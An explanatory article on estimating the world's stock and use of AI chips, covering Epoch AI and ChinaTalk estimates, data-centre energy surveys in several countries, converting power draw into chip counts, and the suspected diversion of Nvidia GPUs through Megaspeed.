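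Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, then uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. Through 2024, for example, analysts put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in 88% of the total, and Microsoft presumably bought few gaming cards, so its share of data-centre revenue was 19% ÷ 0.88, or between 21% and 22%. Epoch AI uses 21%. To estimate how many chips each company bought, it multiplies the company's share by estimated chip sales and makes a small adjustment because the largest buyers pay lower prices.

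Companies' total capital spending provides a rough check on estimates of their chip purchases. Analysts had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Meta. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen, even as Meta spent far more on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate to about 13%.

The method depends on Nvidia's exact wording. Nvidia sometimes gives a share for "large cloud service providers" and sometimes for "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI infers that only the second term includes Meta. Direct evidence is scarce, and sources disagree. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000.

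SpaceX's xAI is an exception, because Epoch AI estimates its chips from the data-centre capacity it has in operation. The xAI figure covers only chips that are running, while Microsoft's covers all chips sold to it. Any accelerators xAI has in storage fall into the "Other" category.

In its latest overall figures, for the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100e, nearly 4 million of it in TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The companies that use chips don't always own them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs.

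### One million chips counted twice

Epoch AI announced those shares on 6 April 2026. Nine days later it removed about 1 million H100e, or 5%, from the total (*Changelog*, 2026). The error was in "Other", which Epoch AI calculates by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total for all chips. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so it counted them under both Oracle and "Other".

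In a simplified example, the world has 20 million H100e and the named owners have 15 million, including 1 million at Oracle. "Other" should then be 5 million. If someone leaves Oracle out of the subtraction, "Other" becomes 6 million and the owners add up to 21 million. Each line still looks reasonable by itself, and there is no outside figure for "Other" to check it against.

If Epoch AI calculated the shares from the uncorrected total, each named owner's true share was about a twentieth higher. The five American companies would have had about 74% rather than 70%, and China would still have had between 5% and 6%.

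The correction brought the total into line with the one in Epoch AI's second database, which covers chip sales. A statistical office would run that comparison before every release. The check reveals chips that an analyst has counted twice or left out, but not chips assigned to the wrong owner. If Epoch AI attributed half a million chips to Oracle that belonged to a smaller cloud company, the total would still be right.

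The same mistake could happen again. At the end of April, Epoch AI added an estimate of the chips smuggled to China. Each of those chips was first bought legally, so adding it to China's total means subtracting it from another owner's. Broadcom also plans to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so a method that assigns every TPU to Google would have to change.

### Counting from the data centres up

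Another way to measure the stock is to list the places where chips are running and add up the chips. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, and found 501 systems that started between 2019 and early 2025, plus 225 older ones. For each system they looked for the number and type of chips, the owner, the location and the start date.

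"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that its list of systems covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025, partly because owners choose what to publish. Google, for instance, says little about where it uses its TPUs. The list also excludes any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time it started. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of them to be included. A data centre with 758 H100s, the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule, would have been too small.

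The gap between the list and the sales figures is partly due to the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Pilz and colleagues based their analysis on systems they could confirm were operating, whereas sales figures include chips that are not yet running. If a fifth of the chips sold were not yet running, a list covering 15% of the chips sold would cover about 19% of those in use, and would still miss most of the world's capacity.

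Scaling the list up to a world total would reproduce the estimates of chip production and sales with extra error, because Pilz and colleagues worked out the list's coverage by comparing it with those estimates. They put coverage at 10% to 20%, so the multiplier could be anything from five to ten. The list is better evidence for a minimum and for details that sales figures lack, such as when a particular system started operating.

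Epoch AI has since turned to the largest data centres, using satellite images and building permits to track their construction, power and computing capacity. In early 2026 Epoch AI said in its FAQ that the list still included only a minority of the world's stock, but gave no percentage.

Even a perfect count of China's chips would not show whether they were in a few large clusters or spread across hundreds of small ones, so close study of individual sites is still useful. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

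### Two estimates of China's computing power

In 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power, calculated in opposite directions. The supply estimate adds up chips from four sources.

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
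| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

The largest item, chips in data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies, is also the least certain. ChinaTalk added up reports of these data centres, many of them in South-east Asia, and then multiplied the total to allow for unreported ones. A stock equation for China would leave these chips out and give about 1.8 million H100e.

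ChinaTalk adds the four low figures to get the low end of its range for the total, and the four high figures to get the high end. If the errors are unrelated, all four are unlikely to reach their extremes at once, and a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

The demand estimate came out the next day, in an article also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do and asks how many chips that would take:

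- Inference, which means running finished models for users, needs 237,000 H100e working continuously. The article assumes that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
- Training new models takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Training clusters work for about four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 more.
- Together these make about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment, and divides by 20% to get 2.8 million.

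The article quotes the supply figure as 2.7 million, slightly below the published 2.8 million. Either way, the two estimates almost agree. They were made separately and compared only when finished, and they use quite different evidence, with one based on chip sales and the other on numbers of users. Both articles treat the agreement as encouraging, though the second acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

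The last step of the demand estimate probably counts idle time twice. The 558,000 chips already include those idle between requests or training runs. On average, 237,000 chips are running inference and 34,000 are training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), for a total of 271,000. If those are 20% of the stock, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

The original result could still hold if 20% meant the share of chips in service, whether or not they are busy. Four-fifths of China's chips would then be in transit, in storage or waiting to be switched on. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, that would require an average delay of 20 months before chips enter service, which is hard to believe even with heavy stockpiling.

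The near-perfect match is therefore weak evidence of the true number. The 20% comes from conversations and from what ChinaTalk calls the common range of 10% to 30%. That range gives 1.9 million to 5.6 million by the article's own method, or 0.9 million to 2.7 million if idle time is counted only once. The two estimates are also not fully independent if other people arrived at the common range by comparing workloads with estimates of the chip stock. The supply figure deserves more weight because most of its parts start from sales or named data centres.

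A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's supply article cites an official figure for China's AI computing capacity, 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, but the reader doesn't say at what precision the operations are counted. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so if the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's supply estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million.

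Estimates of China's share of the world total differ for a simpler reason: they count different things.

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | 15% | Systems in China that appear in public sources |
| Epoch AI, owners, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought through official channels |
| Epoch AI, imports, 2022 to June 2026 | About 10% | Chips in China, including those it makes |
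| ChinaTalk, 2026 | 14% | Chips in China, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |

Smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei account for most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Chinese companies' official purchases come to a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling adds 660,000, and ChinaTalk's figures for those designers add about 200,000. The total is at least 1.9 million, or between 9% and 10% of the world's 20 million.

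### What H100-equivalents leave out

All these totals use H100e, which measures only how fast a chip can calculate, not how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the H100's connections to other chips, which was enough to satisfy the 2022 export rules. The H800's peak speed is about the same as the H100's, so 116,000 H800s count as 116,000 H100e. But they would have been less useful than the same number of H100s for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data.

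By contrast, converting by peak speed understates the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but plenty of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 for inference would raise China's legal purchases from 460,000 to 1.7 million H100e.

Memory matters so much because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory. A chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, however fast it can calculate.

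Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that the index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. In the standard task, each request already has 262,000 tokens of context in memory, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones.

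On this index, one of Nvidia's GB300s is worth eight H200s, a much larger ratio than that of their peak computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, provided 73% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power. Per unit of peak computing power, Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as all other chips combined.

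The index models what hardware could do, without accounting for software quality. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. The GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 holds if the H200 would fall short by the same proportion. But programmers have had longer to tune software for the H200, so it may come closer to its prediction, in which case the advantage could be as small as fourfold.

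Inference capacity will probably grow more slowly than the 4.6-fold increase of the past year. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller gain, with one Nvidia VR200 equivalent to about 2.2 GB300s in Epoch AI's model.

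## Measuring how much compute is used

An estimate of the installed stock counts an idle accelerator the same as one that runs day and night. To measure how much compute is used, statisticians also need to know how long the chips run and how much of their processing capacity they use while running.

A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, much like the spindle hour in the cotton survey. Utilisation is the amount of use as a share of the maximum possible. Operations performed is the number of calculations the chips carried out:

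**operations performed = busy chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak speed reached**

The 900 accelerators in the earlier example began operating on 1 March. Suppose they are H100s, and that customers rent them for 600,000 of the month's 669,600 chip-hours but use them for only 450,000. While in use, the chips average 40% of their peak speed because they often wait for data.

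| Measure for March | Chip-hours | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 669,600 | 100% |
| Rented | 600,000 | 90% |
| Busy | 450,000 | 67% |
| Equivalent at peak speed | 180,000 | 27% |

The chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations that month. Their utilisation is 90%, 67% or 27%, depending on whether it means the share of time they are rented, the share of time they are busy, or the share of their maximum possible calculations that they perform. ChinaTalk's demand estimate for China has the same ambiguity, and doubles or halves depending on what "20% working" means.

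The figures come from different records, and nobody is sure to have all of them.

| Record | Who has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity readings from the chip | Whoever manages the server | The purpose of the work |
| Electricity meter | Data-centre operator, power company | Number and model of chips |
| Rental bills | Cloud seller | How busy the chips were |
| Job logs | Customer | Other customers' use |

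The most common utilisation reading on Nvidia's chips is the share of time in which at least one task was running, so it can reach 100% while most of the chip's circuits are idle. A colocation company, which rents out space and power to customers who bring their own servers, may have only electricity meter readings. If a government surveyed every data centre, it would probably get electricity figures from nearly all of them, chip-hours from some and operations performed from very few.

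### American surveys of data centres

The official surveys that come closest to measuring compute use cover electricity, and in the United States they are only beginning. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* explains that federal surveys of utilities tend to class customers only as residential, commercial, industrial or transport, so they do not count data centres separately.

Researchers fill the gap with models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) combines equipment shipments with each device's modelled electricity use and simulations of cooling. In its central case, data centres use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Because the calculation starts from a count of equipment, the result can't be used as an independent check on the number of chips.

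A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 very large US data centres used 82 TWh of electricity in the year to April 2025. It confirmed the sites with satellite images and maps, then multiplied each one's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed load, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The sites' maximum capacity averaged 39.9 megawatts, so they would have used 141 TWh at full load, and the central estimate implies an average load of 58%. Other assumptions about load give estimates from 68 to 99 TWh, as The Vanguard USA's *Study* (2026) reports.

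Power companies have better information. The study's 142 sites in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, but Grist notes that Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, put data centres' share of its Virginia subsidiary's sales at 28%. The two percentages are of different totals, and the study left out smaller sites, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Energy Department's statistics agency, tried to survey data centres directly in 2018. It approached 50 as part of a wider survey of commercial buildings, and only 26% responded, according to EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021). The agency also had no complete list of data centres to sample from.

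The EIA tried again in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered yearly electricity consumption, on-site generation, type of data centre, age, floor area, cooling and "server metrics", according to a letter the agency sent to Senator Elizabeth Warren the next month (EIA, 2026). Companies could decline to answer, and each received only some of the questions. The agency planned to use the results to design a mandatory national survey and did not regard them as official statistics.

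On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed the survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend about 8.7 hours each on the form, compared with 11 minutes for the average form in USDA's group of surveys. It plans to start in 2027, collecting figures for the previous year, and to publish only aggregates. The notice does not itemise the questions, so it is unclear whether EIA will ask for the number of accelerators. The notice also does not settle whether companies will have to answer.

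The size threshold would suit a chip survey well. An accelerator and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 to 2 kilowatts at full load, so a 1-megawatt site holds about 500 to 770 of them. The November 2026 export rule starts to require a licence at 758 H100s, which would draw just under 1 megawatt, so a government in South-east Asia that copied the American threshold would reach most sites large enough for that rule to matter. A yearly survey would be too slow, though, because if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a year-old figure would be only about 40% of the current total.

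商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 directing EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing electricity survey. This may create a second American record, and EIA could then compare what utilities sold to data centres with what data centres reported using, as USDA compared two records of cotton exports. Electricity that a site generates for itself would appear only in the data centre's answer. 商傳媒 also reports that federal regulators approved a register of customers that use 50 megawatts or more, covering the PJM grid in the eastern United States.

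Texas has moved faster. After a directive from the governor, its grid operator, ERCOT, sent data center developers more than 250 questions about electricity, water, tax breaks and effects on nearby communities. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that developers answered for 95% of the projects in the audit. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish the answers for each of the more than 400 projects. By 3 December, developers had agreed for only six, and ERCOT offered to replace exact coordinates with the name of the county. Companies are evidently much more willing to give such figures to a regulator than to let competitors and neighbours see them.

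### Europe's compulsory scheme

The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to send figures to a European database by 15 May each year, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The European Commission publishes aggregates from the database on a public dashboard.

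*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a study for the Commission led by the consultancy EY, lists 24 indicators, none of which is a count of accelerators. They include installed power, the electricity used by the whole site and by its IT equipment, floor area, water, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic.

The closest indicator is "ICT capacity for servers", but the industry has not yet applied it in a way that suits AI. The Green Grid's *TGG's Position on the Metric to Calculate ICT Server Capacity* (2024) proposed measuring it by the maximum performance of a server's central processors. By that measure, a server with eight H100 GPUs would score no higher than the same server without them. The consultants who assessed the first round left server capacity out of the indicators they analysed.

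Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data for the first round. The rules let operators omit their energy figures that year if they gave a reason, and let colocation companies estimate server capacity when they couldn't get the data.

The study for the Commission uses Germany as its example and counts 335 of 529 data centres there as reporting, though its breakdown by type adds up to only 230. The average site had 2,931 kilowatts of installed IT power, and its IT equipment used 10.49 million kilowatt-hours in the year. That is an average draw of 1,197 kilowatts over 8,760 hours, or 41% of the installed power. This ratio could be misleading if different sites answered the questions on installed power and energy use. It also describes mostly ordinary data centres, where empty racks and idle servers lower the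 figure, so it shouldn't be used as the utilisation of AI chips.

Confidentiality concerns affected the second round, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Netherlands published its results first and in more detail than any other member state, which made persistent errors easier for outsiders to see.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed using the database to grade each site. One of the grades would depend on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total electricity divided by the electricity that IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A, and a PUE above 1.9 would earn a G. An operator could improve its grade by overstating its IT consumption, which is also the figure an analyst would most want for estimating the number of chips.

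### China's national total

China's government publishes a national total of computing power, which the American and European surveys don't. The official figure for AI computing at the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaflops, measures capacity, or what the machines could do if they all ran at full speed. It comes from a speech, without the questionnaire, list of respondents or response rate that outsiders would need to judge its coverage.

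The total equals 1.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. If 10% to 30% of the chips are working at a given moment, the range ChinaTalk quotes, the amount in use could equal anywhere from 80,000 to 480,000 H100s. If the government published the precision, the range would narrow to 160,000 to 480,000 for 16-bit operations, or 80,000 to 240,000 for 8-bit ones. Narrowing it further would require data on use.

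### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia wants to collect figures on both chips and electricity to find out whether imported chips are still in the country. On 12 November 2026 Johari, the trade minister, announced a planned law that would require data centres to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much power they use, where they are, and who operates them. They would also have to name their largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres to import GPUs legally and had then shipped them abroad.

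Operators would also pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, so a site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. The charge is mainly meant to stop companies from holding capacity they won't need for years, but it would also make it more expensive to maintain an empty data centre as cover for re-exports. Of the country's 117 approved projects, 55 are operating.

Later in November, Johari limited the plan to GPUs under US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. This spares operators of ordinary data centres some paperwork, but it weakens the comparison between chips and electricity. Suppose a site declares 10,000 controlled GPUs and also runs 5,000 chips that it needn't declare. If it ships 3,000 of the controlled GPUs abroad and replaces them with more chips it needn't declare, its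 power use could stay about the same. A complete list of accelerators, with the controlled ones marked, would avoid the problem.

Operators also have objections. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements. The ministry doesn't yet have details of the operators' customers in China, and colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Tan called for a secure reporting system that would let officials identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, so the first figures won't be available for some time.

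A more basic difficulty, according to Tom's Hardware, is that electricity use alone cannot give an accurate chip count. Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but a working chip may not draw its rated power. Johari has not specified whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

### From megawatts to chips

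The size of the error can be worked out for a data centre that draws 50 megawatts. Part of that power goes to cooling and power conversion, an overhead measured by PUE. Modern sites typically have a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, and the German averages work out to 1.34. The rest of the power runs the servers, which draw 1.3 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the processors, memory and networking. The lower figure suits an H100 and the upper one a more powerful recent chip.

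**accelerators = site power ÷ PUE ÷ full-load power per accelerator ÷ load**

At full load, the site could hold between about 18,000 accelerators (50,000 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 2) and about 32,000 (50,000 ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.3). If the machines average less than full load, 50 megawatts supplies more of them.

| Average load | Fewest accelerators | Most accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18,000 | 32,000 |
| 80% | 22,000 | 40,000 |
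| 60% | 30,000 | 53,000 |

An official who knows only that the load is between 60% and 100% can only narrow the estimate to between 18,000 and 53,000 accelerators. If 50 megawatts is the size of the grid connection rather than the metered draw, the error is that the estimate is too high rather than too low. A half-filled building with that connection has room for 18,000 to 32,000 accelerators but holds only 9,000 to 16,000. Ordinary servers and storage would lower all of these numbers.

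Suppose the operator had declared 30,000 imported accelerators and secretly shipped 10,000 abroad. The remaining 20,000 would fit comfortably within the range, so the electricity bill would not reveal the loss. The bill could reveal a nearly empty building, since a site that draws only 5 megawatts can't be running more than about 3,200 of these accelerators at full load. Even then, the others might be waiting for installation, so someone would have to inspect the site to find out.

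A few more numbers would narrow the range. If the operator reports that every chip is an H100, the full-load range shrinks to 27,000 to 32,000 chips. A separate meter on the IT equipment makes the PUE unnecessary. If that meter shows an average of 40 megawatts, it would take 31,000 H100s at full load to draw that much power, or 34,000 to 38,000 at 80% to 90% load.

Hourly readings also help, because the busiest hour gives a minimum chip count. If the IT equipment drew 45 megawatts in that hour, and a server can't exceed 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the site has at least 34,600 H100s, whatever the average load. This assumes that no other large equipment is on the same meter. An operator could report the chip model, the IT meter readings and the busiest hour without naming any customers, so these would be sensible questions for Malaysia to add.

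OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed the electrical power of its computing capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts that power into H100 equivalents (H100e).

| End of year | Power, gigawatts | Estimated H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1,600 |
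| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1,100 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its power grew about 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Multiplying the 2025 power figure by the 2023 capacity per watt would give about 980,000 H100e, little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate. Even when a company's power is known, its computing capacity remains quite uncertain, because capacity per watt depends on the mix of chips, which Epoch AI had to assume for OpenAI. Its 90% range for 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. The top is about 1.75 times the bottom, roughly the same spread as for the 50-megawatt site at full load.

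### Who uses the chips

Even a perfect count of the chips in a building would not show who was using them. Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre, a Singaporean cloud company owns the servers in it, and a Chinese AI developer rents them over the internet. The chips appear in Malaysia in customs and electricity records and in Singapore in the ownership accounts, while their output goes to the developer in China. The data centre's owner can report power use. The cloud company can report hours of use and the name on the account, which may be that of a subsidiary or reseller, but only the developer knows what the chips were doing.

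Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) calls on Congress to have EIA collect separate figures for the electricity data centres use for IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and to separate training from inference. A survey of buildings can get the first three figures from operators' meters. But a colocation company can't reliably tell whether its customers' servers are running training or inference, so EIA would have to ask cloud sellers or developers for that split.

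In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute capacity each of five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. It based these on the developers' power disclosures where available, and otherwise on company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

| Developer | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
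| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of the roughly 20 million that designers had sold by then. The rest includes chips not yet running, chips at smaller developers and Chinese companies, and the many that cloud companies rent to other customers or use for their own products. Ownership and use can differ widely even within one company. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about a third of that.

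Epoch AI is least certain about Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips among AI research, other products and outside customers. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order could easily be reversed. The range for xAI is narrow because there is better evidence about its data centres, but the estimate may become less certain, since SpaceX has begun renting out some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Assigning all of SpaceX's chips to xAI in 2026 would therefore count some of them twice.

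These estimates cover the capacity a developer has in use, so they don't show how heavily the chips were used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally in 2025 between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its users, and that a larger share went to research and development in 2024.

There is much less evidence on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Companies could legally rent chips there that they could not import, until the November 2026 rule began to require licences for large amounts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as reported by Nikkei Asia and by Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already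 rent about 1 million H100e abroad, 37% of its total for China.

The two estimates are closer than they look. ChinaTalk puts the capacity inside China, including smuggled chips, at 1.8 million H100e. If chips rented abroad made up a quarter of the combined total, they would amount to about 600,000 H100e, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. At the top of the range, 1.8 million, they would make up about half of the capacity Chinese companies use. The rented share therefore seems to be at least a quarter, though ChinaTalk's figure includes an allowance for unreported sites. The share may also fall if the licence requirement works.

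Knowing which chips a company used doesn't reveal where the chips were. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If so, the companies might have rented the chips in Malaysia or used smuggled ones in China. An estimate of China's compute use would not distinguish between the two, but only renting would create billing records at a foreign cloud company.

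## Estimating how many chips have been diverted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, uses much the same balance as the cotton statisticians. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors compare the stock they measure with the stock they expect from the records, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Nobody can measure plutonium in a tank of liquid exactly, so there is nearly always some difference, and it is significant only if it exceeds the measurement error. If the errors are random, a gap of more than three standard deviations would arise by chance less than once in 300 balances.

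At a large plant, a dangerous loss of plutonium can be smaller than the measurement error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. A thief could take 8 kilograms, roughly what the IAEA regards as enough for one bomb, without causing a suspicious discrepancy between the plant's records and its measurements. Finished fuel assemblies are easier to check because inspectors can count them, so measurement error can't explain a shortfall of even one.

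AI chips can also be counted, but only by someone with access to them. An analyst who estimates the world total from revenue and prices is in much the same position as the inspector with the tank. A 5% error in the total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be 1 million H100e, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for all chips smuggled to China. The standard deviation would have to be below about 1.1% of the total for a gap of 660,000 to exceed three standard deviations. Outside estimates are far less accurate than that, and the double counting that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was about 1 million H100e.

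Diverting chips to China does not change the world total, so a useful balance would have to compare the number of chips sold outside China with the number still outside it, which nobody has counted.

### A gap of 50,000 GPUs at Megaspeed

At a single company, the gap between imported and catalogued chips can be much larger than the error. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia GPUs and rents them out, many of them to China's Alibaba. Bloomberg analysed Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025 (recounted in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?*, 2025). Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs (quoted by Epoch AI).

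**136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for, or 37% of imports**

A 5% error in the import figure would be 6,800 GPUs, about a seventh of the gap. Small errors in the records therefore can't explain the gap, but the two figures might not cover the same places or dates.

The missing GPUs could have been in storage. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and the hardware had not gone to China, but it wouldn't say whether the stored quantities matched the gap. Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips should be counted in the closing stock, because leaving them out would make slow installation look like smuggling.

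Timing could also explain part of the gap. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that. At about $34,000 per GPU, the average for Megaspeed's imports, that would be about 23,000 GPUs. If they are part of the 136,000, and Nvidia made its catalogue before they arrived, they account for nearly half the gap.

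The mix of models gives more reason for suspicion. More than half of the imported hardware was of the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of GPUs, the figures are inconsistent, because Megaspeed would have imported fewer than 68,000 older GPUs while the catalogue contained about 80,000. If it refers to value, the figures are consistent. At about $25,600 for an older GPU and an assumed $50,000 for a Blackwell, $4.6 billion split equally would buy 90,000 older GPUs and 46,000 Blackwells. Most of the missing GPUs would then be Blackwells, which Chinese buyers had most reason to smuggle. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 50,000 missing GPUs were Blackwells, which makes them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

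A material balance should start from deliveries rather than orders, because companies can cancel or delay an order. International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts for Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion, nearly three times its recorded imports. The difference is still worth investigating, because customs data from two countries would miss hardware delivered elsewhere.

Bloomberg found loan documents in which a Chinese company offered the 72-chip Blackwell rack reported in Shanghai as collateral, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The company was a service provider to Megaspeed, and the data centre where the rack was installed has ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese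 data center*. Even if Megaspeed did, the rack would account for about 0.1% of the gap.

Nobody has charged Megaspeed with a crime. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). A listed company can receive US exports only under a licence, which officials refuse by default (Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). The department listed the companies because it thought they could help move chips to unapproved buyers, but the listing doesn't establish where the 50,000 GPUs went.

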